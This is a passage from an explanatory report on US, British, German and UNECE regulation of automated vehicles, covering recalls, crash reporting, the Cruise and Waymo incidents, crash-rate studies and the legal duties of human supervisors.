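2. Its defect investigators open a preliminary evaluation and send the company questions, which it must answer. They might ask how many similar incidents it knows of and which software the taxis were running. If the answers don't settle the matter, the investigators move on to a more detailed engineering analysis.
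3. The company usually decides for itself that the software has a safety defect, often while the investigation is still open. It then has five working days to send NHTSA a report describing the defect, the vehicles affected and the planned remedy. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, but it may have to prove its case in court.
4. Engineers change the software and send the new version to the fleet. A company that operates its own taxis may finish this before the public hears about the recall.
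5. NHTSA watches for further incidents. If the taxis still block ambulances, it can challenge the remedy, and the company may have to recall the software again.

From then on, every taxi in the fleet treats ambulances differently. The company's engineers have specified this new behaviour in response to a particular failure, and NHTSA does not have to approve it first. The recall report may describe in detail what the taxis did wrong but give only a sentence or two on what they will do instead.

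Recalls build up a set of expectations in this way, a little like case law. Waymo has recalled about 3,500 vehicles after one entered floodwater in Texas, as ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes, so any developer now knows that NHTSA will treat this as a defect. Unlike a court ruling, which can bind people in later cases, a recall binds only the company that carries it out. A competitor whose cars have the same fault would be wise to fix it, but the recall report alone doesn't oblige it to. Developers also learn more from recalls about what is unacceptable than about what is good enough. They can learn from the Texas case that their cars must not drive into a flood, but they still have to decide how deep a puddle the cars may drive through.

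### The Standing General Order

NHTSA can look for patterns only in incidents it hears about. Its older reporting system was poorly suited to automated vehicles because manufacturers reported quarterly, had to include a death only if someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles were automated.

In June 2021 NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. It covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, where a human is still driving. A crash counts if the system was on during the impact or the 30 seconds before it, so a company must still report if the system switched itself off at the last moment.

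NHTSA has amended the order three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2023 amendment introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, according to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023). The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several requirements.

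| Type of crash | Previous version | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within one day if the crash involved one | Report within five days if a vehicle struck one |
| Airbag goes off | Report within five days | The same |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | The same, but only for automated driving systems |
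| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The penalty for failing to report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs until April 2028.

NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said that companies would "spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). The agency gave fuller reasons in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. NHTSA estimates that the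 changes will cut annual reporting work from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

The longer deadline probably does little harm, since an investigation takes months anyway. A bigger weakness is that the order covers only crashes. If an automated taxi holds up an ambulance for ten minutes without touching anything, the company does not have to report it under the order, even if the patient dies. ITS America (2025), an association for transport technology, proposed requiring a report whenever emergency workers have to get an automated vehicle moved out of their way. NHTSA can investigate incidents that aren't crashes, but it has to find out about them by other means.

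The public also learns less than NHTSA does, because a company may ask the agency to keep confidential the system's version, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the narrative of what happened. An outsider would most need the narrative to judge the vehicle's choices.

### Whether harm has to come first

The main criticism of this approach is that it leaves road users to discover defects, sometimes by being injured. The United States has no type approval, so a company can put an automated vehicle that meets the equipment standards on the road without any federal examination of how it drives. Vincent (2021) criticised the lack of federal regulation of an automated vehicle's "driver" and proposed performance and process standards.

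A defender of NHTSA could reply that the legal test for a recall is unreasonable risk, so nobody has to be injured first. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses, although it had reported no injuries. Approval before sale also misses some problems, which is why the UN's 2026 rules also require companies to monitor their vehicles in use. And if automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, a long approval process leads to additional deaths, which nobody counts.

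How convincing this is depends on the kind of error. Suppose each of a fleet's 3,500 taxis meets an ambulance once a month and blocks it 1 time in 100. The fleet then blocks 35 ambulances a month. City officials will complain within weeks, and with luck the company will fix the software before a delay kills anyone.

Now suppose the same fleet has a fault that kills someone once every 500 million miles. If each taxi drives 4,000 miles a month, the fleet covers 168 million miles a year, so the fault causes a death about every three years. Unless someone finds the cause in the vehicle's data after the first death, several people could die before anyone sees a pattern. Testing before sale might also miss a fault this rare, but the company at least has to look for it to make a good safety case.

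Choices between victims are also rare. If a company programmed its cars to protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians, each crash would look like a separate accident, and NHTSA might never discover the policy. Recalls are therefore a poor substitute for the disclosure the agency requested in 2016.

### The system as driver, and the role of the states

In February 2016, before it published its first policy, NHTSA had to decide who counted as the driver of a driverless car. Google was planning a car without a steering wheel or pedals, partly because it worried that passengers with controls might interfere. But many federal standards refer to the driver, for example by requiring that the driver be able to see a display. In a letter to Google, NHTSA's chief counsel agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver when interpreting these standards. One standard still required a foot-operated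 brake, which a self-driving system couldn't use, so Google would need an exemption or a change to the rule.

The letter was only about federal equipment standards, and it did not make the system liable for a crash or give it a driving licence. But it shows why the division of work between NHTSA and the states is hard to apply when the vehicle is also the driver. In 2017 NHTSA asked the states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving to the federal government, while they kept their power over traffic law. A ban on blocking ambulances, for example, is an ordinary traffic law, but a company can obey it only by changing how its software performs.

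California now uses traffic violations roughly as NHTSA uses crashes. When police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The department issues the companies' permits and can restrict or suspend them. Officers can issue a notice even when there was no crash, so the state can learn about bad driving that the Standing General Order doesn't cover.

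Among other states, Texas has a new law for driverless vehicles, and several are drafting rules for automated trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026). In Washington, D.C., a bill on deploying autonomous vehicles failed in a council committee in November 2026 amid concerns about jobs and public safety, according to *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026).

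Cities often have little authority over the automated vehicles on their streets. San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo to the federal government in July 2026, after traffic jams on Independence Day and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

### Federal plans in 2025 and 2026

The US Department of Transportation announced a new AV Framework in April 2025. Sedgwick (2025), a consultancy, lists its three principles: keeping current operations safe, removing unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enabling commercial deployment. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the first two actions under the framework relaxed the crash-reporting order and extended an exemption programme for automated vehicles to include those built in the United States.

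NHTSA then turned to equipment rules written for human drivers. In June 2026, ten years after its letter to Google, it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system will drive (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). In October it proposed further equipment changes for these vehicles, including cyan lights (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

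The agency's plans for driving behaviour would be a bigger change. In an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency wanted to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things an automated vehicle must be able to do in traffic, and devise tests for them. He wanted objective standards, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

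An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda scheduled the first step, a request for comments, for October 2026. A formal proposal would still have to follow. The entry classifies the plan as deregulatory, even though it would create a new set of tests, because companies currently face differing state laws and a federal standard would generally override state standards on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance.

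NHTSA had much of this material in 2016. Its first policy gave 28 examples of behavioural competencies, including responding to work zones and to emergency vehicles. In 2017 the agency removed the list and only mentioned the research behind it. By the summer of 2026, Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and Morrison was telling developers to stop their vehicles getting in firefighters' way. If NHTSA had started writing tests early, they might not have prevented either problem, because a car that copes with cones on a test track can still misread a real construction site. But the agency would by now have had years of practice in writing them.

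Meanwhile, the agency is revising its guidance. It asked for comments on interim guidance in July 2026, and the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) responded with a list of proposed changes. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) asks NHTSA to address the trouble first responders have moving driverless vehicles away from emergency scenes, and to set expectations for remote assistance.

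Congress has been trying to legislate since 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act but the Senate did not. A new House bill with the same name, from early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case and let them deploy many more vehicles that don't meet the equipment standards. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. ITS America had also called for compulsory safety cases, and wanted the Department of Transportation to help define common criteria and metrics for them.

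## Can driving behaviour be specified in advance? Evidence from the road

Germany, Britain, UNECE and NHTSA first disagree about how much of a vehicle's behaviour a regulator should specify before the vehicle goes on the road. Three American cases show what has gone wrong in practice. A Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Waymo's taxis began driving past stopped school buses in September 2025, and a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in January 2026. Only American law applied to these vehicles, so we can judge the other approaches only by working out how their texts would have applied.

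### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but could not avoid her, and she fell underneath. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the taxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Fortune (2024) reported that the system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over.

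Pulling over is usually right after a minor crash, because it clears the lane. Cruise had specified a sensible response, but the system applied it in the wrong situation. More detailed instructions on how to pull over would not have helped. A rule against moving after hitting a person until a human has checked would have helped, but that rule is much easier to think of now than it was before the crash.

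Cruise's disclosure was also incomplete. The company gave NHTSA a video of the whole incident on 3 October, but the written report it filed that day and the follow-up report on 11 October left out everything after the first stop. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a crash report until 3 November. NHTSA asserted that the company knew about it when it filed both earlier reports. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly for two years on its software updates, its vehicles' traffic violations and the metrics it used to judge their safety.

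Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both General Motors and Cruise, and that its report contained almost nothing about dealings between the two. Whatever the motive, anyone who read only the first two written reports would have thought the taxi hit the woman and stayed where it was.

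### Waymo and the school buses

Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. Waymo's taxis could do this. They also had features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", a category that included school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. A taxi waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

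Both aims are reasonable, and a developer who wants a taxi to make way for ambulances needs something like the second. In this case, the software wrongly put the second aim ahead of the first.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its vehicles driving around a stopped school bus on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so or planned to.

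The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

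In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations cover only the violations that somebody catches.

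### A child near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi was driving away from an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, where it had just dropped off a passenger. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the street and ran across from behind a large SUV. The taxi braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the taxi's speed as 17 mph. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

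Waymo's taxi slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. According to the model in Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference matters a great deal for a child's safety.

The comparison begins when the girl appears, however, and gives the modelled driver the same starting speed. It doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly already. A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. Here it fell by at least 17² − 6², or 253. Since 15² is only 225, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at 15 mph before it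 reached her. (A slower car would also have arrived later, when the girl was somewhere else.)

NHTSA focused on how the taxi drove before it braked. Its investigation, announced in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), examines whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the children in the area.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a model that could help with this, called ReD (Reference Driver), which it built with Delft University of Technology. Waymo's earlier model mainly covered when a human would react to a threat. ReD can also simulate a careful and competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. A regulator could use such a model to estimate what speed that driver would have chosen outside the school. The manufacturer would then supply both the car and the standard for judging it, but Waymo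 has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least examine it.

### The four approaches on the same cases

The table sets out what each approach would have required. The British column relies on the draft principles of June 2026.

| Case | German statute | British standard | UNECE tests and safety case | US recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging | Avoid and reduce harm | Respond as a careful driver would, by checking on the person before moving | Evidence that the car won't move off with someone underneath; the formulas for motorway driving end at the impact | A software fix after the injury |
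| School buses | Obey traffic law, and refer any manoeuvre that would break it to a human | Obey traffic law, with an acceptably low risk of infractions | Obey local traffic rules without unreasonably disrupting traffic, and monitor the results | A software fix after the violations, even without a crash |
| Santa Monica | Avoid and reduce harm, with no guidance on speed | Predict hazards and take care around children | Do not cause a collision, and match a competent and careful driver | A fix only if the taxi's behaviour posed an unreasonable risk |

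The German ban on weighing people's personal characteristics would have made no difference in any of these cases, because none involved a choice between victims. The ordinary duties in section 1e would have mattered more. Passing a stopped school bus breaks traffic law, so a German developer would have had to prevent it or have the car stop and ask a person. But the taxi in Austin did stop and ask on 12 January. German law also requires a vehicle to refuse a dangerous instruction, but that helps little if the vehicle is asking because it can't determine whether the bus's signals are on.

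Applying Britain's standard leads to a sensible result in all three cases. Whether it would have prevented the incidents depends on what the assessors tested before authorising the vehicle. An examiner who saw a taxi pass a loading school bus would presumably fail it, but a taxi tested before August 2025 might have waited correctly. No ordinary test drive would include another car throwing a pedestrian under the vehicle, so somebody would have to think of simulating it.

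A safety case is the best place for that kind of thinking. Any collision with a pedestrian can leave a person under the car, so a competent list of hazards should include that possibility, even if Cruise could not foresee the hit-and-run driver. An assessor could then ask how the system checks for a person before moving, though the Nimrod review showed that an assessor might not ask. A safety case should also cover how the company tests software changes. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its system predicted other vehicles' movements, and this disrupted its behaviour around school buses. A good safety management system would repeat the earlier tests after a change like that.

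However, the UN's 2026 rules would not have specified whether Waymo should prioritise obeying traffic rules or avoiding disruption. A developer still has to notice when these aims conflict and rank them correctly.

A recall can't prevent the first failure, but it can follow quickly. Cruise recalled its software in November 2023, about a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo finished updating every vehicle eight weeks after the first known case of one passing a stopped school bus, but a year later NHTSA was still asking whether the update had worked.

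### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These cases are weak evidence of how safe the vehicles are overall. The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order for crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving, which left 736. Many of these were scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report, so the researchers read every narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no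 human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. The researchers compared these 64 with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
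| Crashes involving one vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower, possibly by chance |
| Collisions with cyclists | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher, from only three crashes |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

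The method depends on judging severity from narratives that companies had often partly redacted. Almost half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The absence of deaths is weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same 50 million miles. The results apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate, so nobody outside Cruise could have used these data to work out whether its taxis were safer than human drivers.

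Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The company adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and raises the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. The crash data are public, so other researchers can check the results. Waymo's figures agree well enough with the IIHS study that there is no reasonable doubt that its taxis crash much less than the average human driver.

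Britain's standard requires more than average safety. Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, argues for comparing automated vehicles with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the context, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*. Researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Crash rates also leave out the school bus violations, which involved no crashes, so a fleet can have an excellent crash record and still repeatedly do something no careful driver would do.

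### Dilemmas and everyday risk

Critics of the trolley-problem debate argue that cars hardly ever have to choose between victims, and that the ethical choices that matter are the small risk trade-offs in ordinary driving.

The IIHS data offer some indirect support for the first claim. A choice between lives would normally end in a death or a serious injury. Waymo's 64 crashes included no deaths and two serious injuries, plus seven injuries of unknown severity. In 28 of the 64, the taxi was standing still before the crash, so it had no choice of whom to hit. Very few of these crashes are likely to have been trolley cases, although the researchers were not looking for dilemmas, and a crash narrative may not reveal that the car had another option.

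Dilemmas could still be fairly common across a whole country. If one occurred every billion miles, Waymo's fleet would probably not have met one yet. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so automated vehicles doing all of that driving would face about 3,200 dilemmas annually. The evidence that dilemmas are rare is therefore strong for a single car or today's fleets, but much weaker for the future that legislators are planning for.

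The second claim fits the Waymo cases well. Someone has to decide how fast a taxi should pass a school at drop-off time. Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 mph for a quarter of a mile adds about 37 seconds. The taxi in Santa Monica was empty, so the time saved benefited Waymo or its next customer, while the risk fell on children who had no part in the trip. The school bus software also traded children's safety against delay to other vehicles, although nobody at Waymo seems to have intended this.

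These are ethical questions as well as engineering ones. Engineers can estimate how much a lower speed reduces the risk to a child, but they can't work out from that how many seconds of other people's time the reduction is worth. The answer also affects different groups differently, which is much of what worried people about trolley cases.

The two kinds of choice also overlap. If a company cared more about its passengers than about pedestrians, the effect would show up in thousands of small decisions about speed and distance long before it showed up in a fatal crash. Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics covers only unavoidable danger to life, so it doesn't apply to those decisions. The ban is still worth having, because it has few drawbacks and rules out policies that most people would find repugnant, but it covers only a small part of the ethics of driving.

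### Where rules, standards and process duties helped

The school bus cases are good evidence for precise rules. A driver may not pass while the lights are flashing, so a camera on the bus can establish violations and a school district can count them. The rule can also become a test that every software release must pass. Such a test might have caught Waymo's mistake in August 2025. Precise speed rules did not help in Santa Monica, where the taxi was well under the speed limit and the nearby 15 mph zone ended a few car lengths before the collision site. Regulators could extend that zone, but writing a rule for every unusual collision like Cruise's would mean attempting the complete code that the Law Commissions thought impossible.

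A general standard of careful driving covers cases that nobody foresaw, since careful drivers slow down near schools and don't drive off with a person under the car. But engineers can't reliably predict how it will be applied. After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo emphasised how well its taxi had reacted, while NHTSA asked whether it should have been more cautious beforehand. An engineer choosing a speed for school streets in 2025 couldn't have known whether the car would be judged on its reaction or its earlier caution. Driver models such as ReD might reduce this uncertainty if regulators agreed on one in advance.

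Process duties are the most promising way to deal with hazards like the one in San Francisco, because they require companies to look for such hazards before anyone gets hurt. They also help after an incident. Waymo's monitoring recorded its first school bus case three days before the first citation, although its engineers did not identify the cause until October. But these duties rely on what companies find and report, and Cruise twice left the most important fact out of a compulsory report. Much of the evidence in the Waymo cases came from other sources, including the Austin school district's records and a school surveillance camera in Santa Monica. A regulator that relies on safety cases would be wise to collect such evidence itself.

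## What can be asked of the human who supervises

In the Austin school bus case, the taxi stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Most automated vehicles rely on a person at some point, either in the driving seat or in an operations centre, and regulators disagree about how much they can expect of that person. Britain will require someone in the driving seat to take over only when the vehicle issues a clear request. Germany also expects that person to notice when something is obviously wrong. In the United States, most people who use driving automation in their own cars have Level 2 systems, so they must watch the road constantly.

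Research on attention gives good reason to expect little of a human supervisor. People find it harder to watch a task than to do it, and they respond poorly to sudden danger once their eyes and minds have wandered. In 2022 the Law Commissions concluded that the law can't allow people to look away and then hold them accountable for what they failed to notice.

### The user-in-charge

The British rules are in the part of the 2024 Act headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024). Section 46 defines a user-in-charge as a person who is in an authorised vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while a self-driving feature that needs a user-in-charge is on. Nobody in Britain has this status yet, because the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) doesn't let ministers authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect.

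The Law Commissions at first thought a person standing within sight of the vehicle might also qualify, for example while it parked itself. They dropped the idea because someone who has got out may turn around and walk away.

Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for most legal purposes, so they need a licence and adequate eyesight, and must not be impaired. A user who moves to the back seat keeps these duties until another person takes over or the self-driving feature turns off. Section 47 gives the user immunity from any offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the police can't prosecute the user, and the regulator takes the matter up with the company responsible for the car's driving.

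The user keeps a driver's other duties, which include having insurance, securing the load, paying tolls and making sure that children wear seat belts. Some duties were harder to allocate. After a collision, the car must stop, because stopping is part of driving, but the user must exchange details and report the accident.

Dangerous driving was harder still, because the offence includes setting off in a dangerous vehicle. In *R v Crossman*, a driver's badly secured load fell off and killed a pedestrian, and the court convicted him of causing death by reckless driving. The Law Commissions wanted to assure users-in-charge that they could not be guilty of dangerous driving while the car drove itself, so they proposed a separate offence of using a vehicle in an obviously dangerous state. Parliament adopted it, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies.

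A user-in-charge may look away from the road but may not sleep. The Law Commissions recommended making sleep an offence, at least initially, and thought ministers could do this through regulations. In December 2025, the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* confirmed that users must stay awake and in the driving seat. They may watch a built-in screen that switches off when they need to take over driving, but may not use a phone. This is more than many people wanted in 2018, when about half of those who responded to the Law Commissions on the subject opposed any relaxation of the distraction laws for Level 3 vehicles.

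The immunity has a practical weakness, because a defendant will depend on data from equipment that the manufacturer designed. Under section 51, anyone who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the period for taking over had not run out. The best evidence will usually be the car's own record of when the system was on and when it issued an alert.

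### The transition demand

The user-in-charge's main task is to take over after a transition demand. The Law Commissions set three conditions for a system that relies on one:

1. The signal must be clear and reach more than one sense. About one person in six has a hearing impairment, so a sound alone is not enough, and the alert should include something like a vibrating seat.
2. The user must have enough time to understand what is happening on the road before becoming responsible for the driving.
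3. If the user does not respond, the car must reduce the risk of a crash. The Law Commissions expected it at least to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

Under the Act, the transport secretary must impose similar requirements. The car must also keep driving safely and legally during the transition period and give another alert when the period ends.

The Act does not fix the length of the period. UNECE's lane-keeping regulation requires at least ten seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres. According to the Department for Transport, the draft of UNECE's broader 2026 rules had no minimum and left manufacturers to justify their choice in the safety case. This makes sense in principle, because someone reading an email on a quiet motorway probably needs less time than someone absorbed in a film who must take over at a busy junction. But it also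 lets each company choose a figure that suits its commercial interests.

Immunity ends with the transition period, even if the user has not touched the controls. The Law Commissions gave the example of a car that then stops in a motorway lane. Its user could be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily, or possibly of dangerous driving. The Law Commissions wanted users to have a strong reason to respond, though the liability seems harsh, since the company designed the car to stop there.

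Parliament softened the rule. Under section 48, the user keeps the immunity if the offence happened because the car did not deal safely with a missed demand, which its authorisation requires it to do. The user needs only enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

A user who takes over may face a problem the car created. Suppose the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the user takes the wheel a moment before a collision. The Law Commissions first suggested a defence for cases in which a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". Consultees objected that someone who has just looked up from a screen won't drive as well as someone who has been driving for an hour. The final version depends on what could reasonably be expected of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances, and section 47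 follows it. In 2025 the Department for Transport still described the older, stricter test, but the courts will apply the Act.

The table compares the main proposals with what Parliament enacted.

| Issue | Law Commissions, 2022 | 2024 Act, Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit or unlicensed users | Seven new offences, and another for letting such a person take the role | The user counts as the driver, so existing offences apply |
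| Using the system in the wrong conditions | The user loses immunity only by overriding or interfering with the system | Much the same, but it also covers a user who knows that somebody else interfered |
| Missed transition demand | The user becomes responsible as a driver | The same, unless the car fails to handle the missed demand as required |
| Problems just after a handover | A defence for drivers who meet a reasonable standard | Immunity on a similar basis, if the offence results from something the car did |
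| Sudden illness during a transition demand | A new defence in Scotland, with wider reform to follow in England and Wales | No specific defence |

French law gives the driver immunity only if they switched the system on in line with its terms of use. The Law Commissions rejected this condition because manufacturers could write ever longer terms and leave users to decide, for example, whether rain was moderate or heavy. They thought that if a car can't drive itself safely in heavy rain, its self-driving system should not switch on in it.

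### Noticing trouble without an alert

In 2017 Germany allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while a highly automated system was driving. But they must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, and they have to take over when the system prompts them or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using it are no longer met.

There is a reasonable case for this duty. Someone awake in the driving seat will probably notice a violent jolt or a row of cars sounding their horns, and it would be odd if they could lawfully keep watching a film. It is harder to decide what else is obvious. When the upper house of the German parliament considered the law, the examples included bad weather and important road signs. A person answering email could easily miss a sign, and a court would already know that the car had crashed when it decided whether the sign was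 obvious.

The Law Commissions describe other countries' attempts to be more specific. France requires the user of a Level 3 vehicle to take over immediately to make way for an emergency vehicle or obey a police officer. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended that users stay vigilant for emergency vehicles and mechanical failures, and regain control "without undue delay". Both approaches depend on users hearing a siren even if they are not watching the road, but a user might be deaf or playing loud music.

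SAE's definition of Level 3 has a similar problem. It relies on the user to notice an evident failure such as a burst tyre, switch on the hazard lights and pull over. The user will feel the tyre burst but may not be able to deal with it. Incidents involving tyre blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States in 2019. Drivers who are already steering often panic and brake hard, and someone who was reading a moment earlier is unlikely to do better.

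Under the British rule, nobody has to take over the driving without a transition demand. The Law Commissions distinguished monitoring from being receptive, which SAE illustrates with the example of hearing a telephone ring without having sat listening for it. The Commissions worried that any list of events for the user to notice would reflect what the system couldn't do, rather than what a distracted person could do. Under the rule, a car that can't handle an approaching ambulance must detect it and issue a transition demand in time. The user still has to act sensibly in other ways, for example if a small fire starts inside the car.

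An uncomfortable consequence is that a user who looks up, sees the car heading for a cyclist and does nothing commits no driving offence. In 2018 the Law Commissions consulted on an offence of failing to avert a risk, but left it out of their final recommendations. Such an offence might punish some callous users, but it would also encourage nervous ones to grab the wheel while the car was already avoiding the cyclist. A prosecutor would also have to prove what the user had seen.

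### How long people take to respond

In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of how quickly people take over from automated driving. The average time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They responded faster in urgent situations and after practising earlier in the same experiment. They were also faster with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual signal or none, which supports the British emphasis on a clear alert.

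An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds does not show that ten seconds is ample. The measurement usually ends when the person first steers, brakes or takes the controls, which can be well before they understand why they need to. Most of the experiments used simulators, with participants who knew they were being studied. People also responded faster when the situation was urgent, so they may take much longer when it is not. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, some drivers under no time pressure took more than 20 seconds. A review for the British government found no single accepted takeover time.

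The slowest users also matter more here than the average response time. If one user in a hundred failed to respond within ten seconds, a fleet that issued a million transition demands a year would have 10,000 missed ones. The Law Commissions wanted companies to disclose how often they expected users to fail, and this figure is probably more useful to a regulator than the average. Because some users will miss a demand, the car's behaviour afterwards needs as much testing as the alert.

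### Tempe and the moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and relied on the human operator to intervene.

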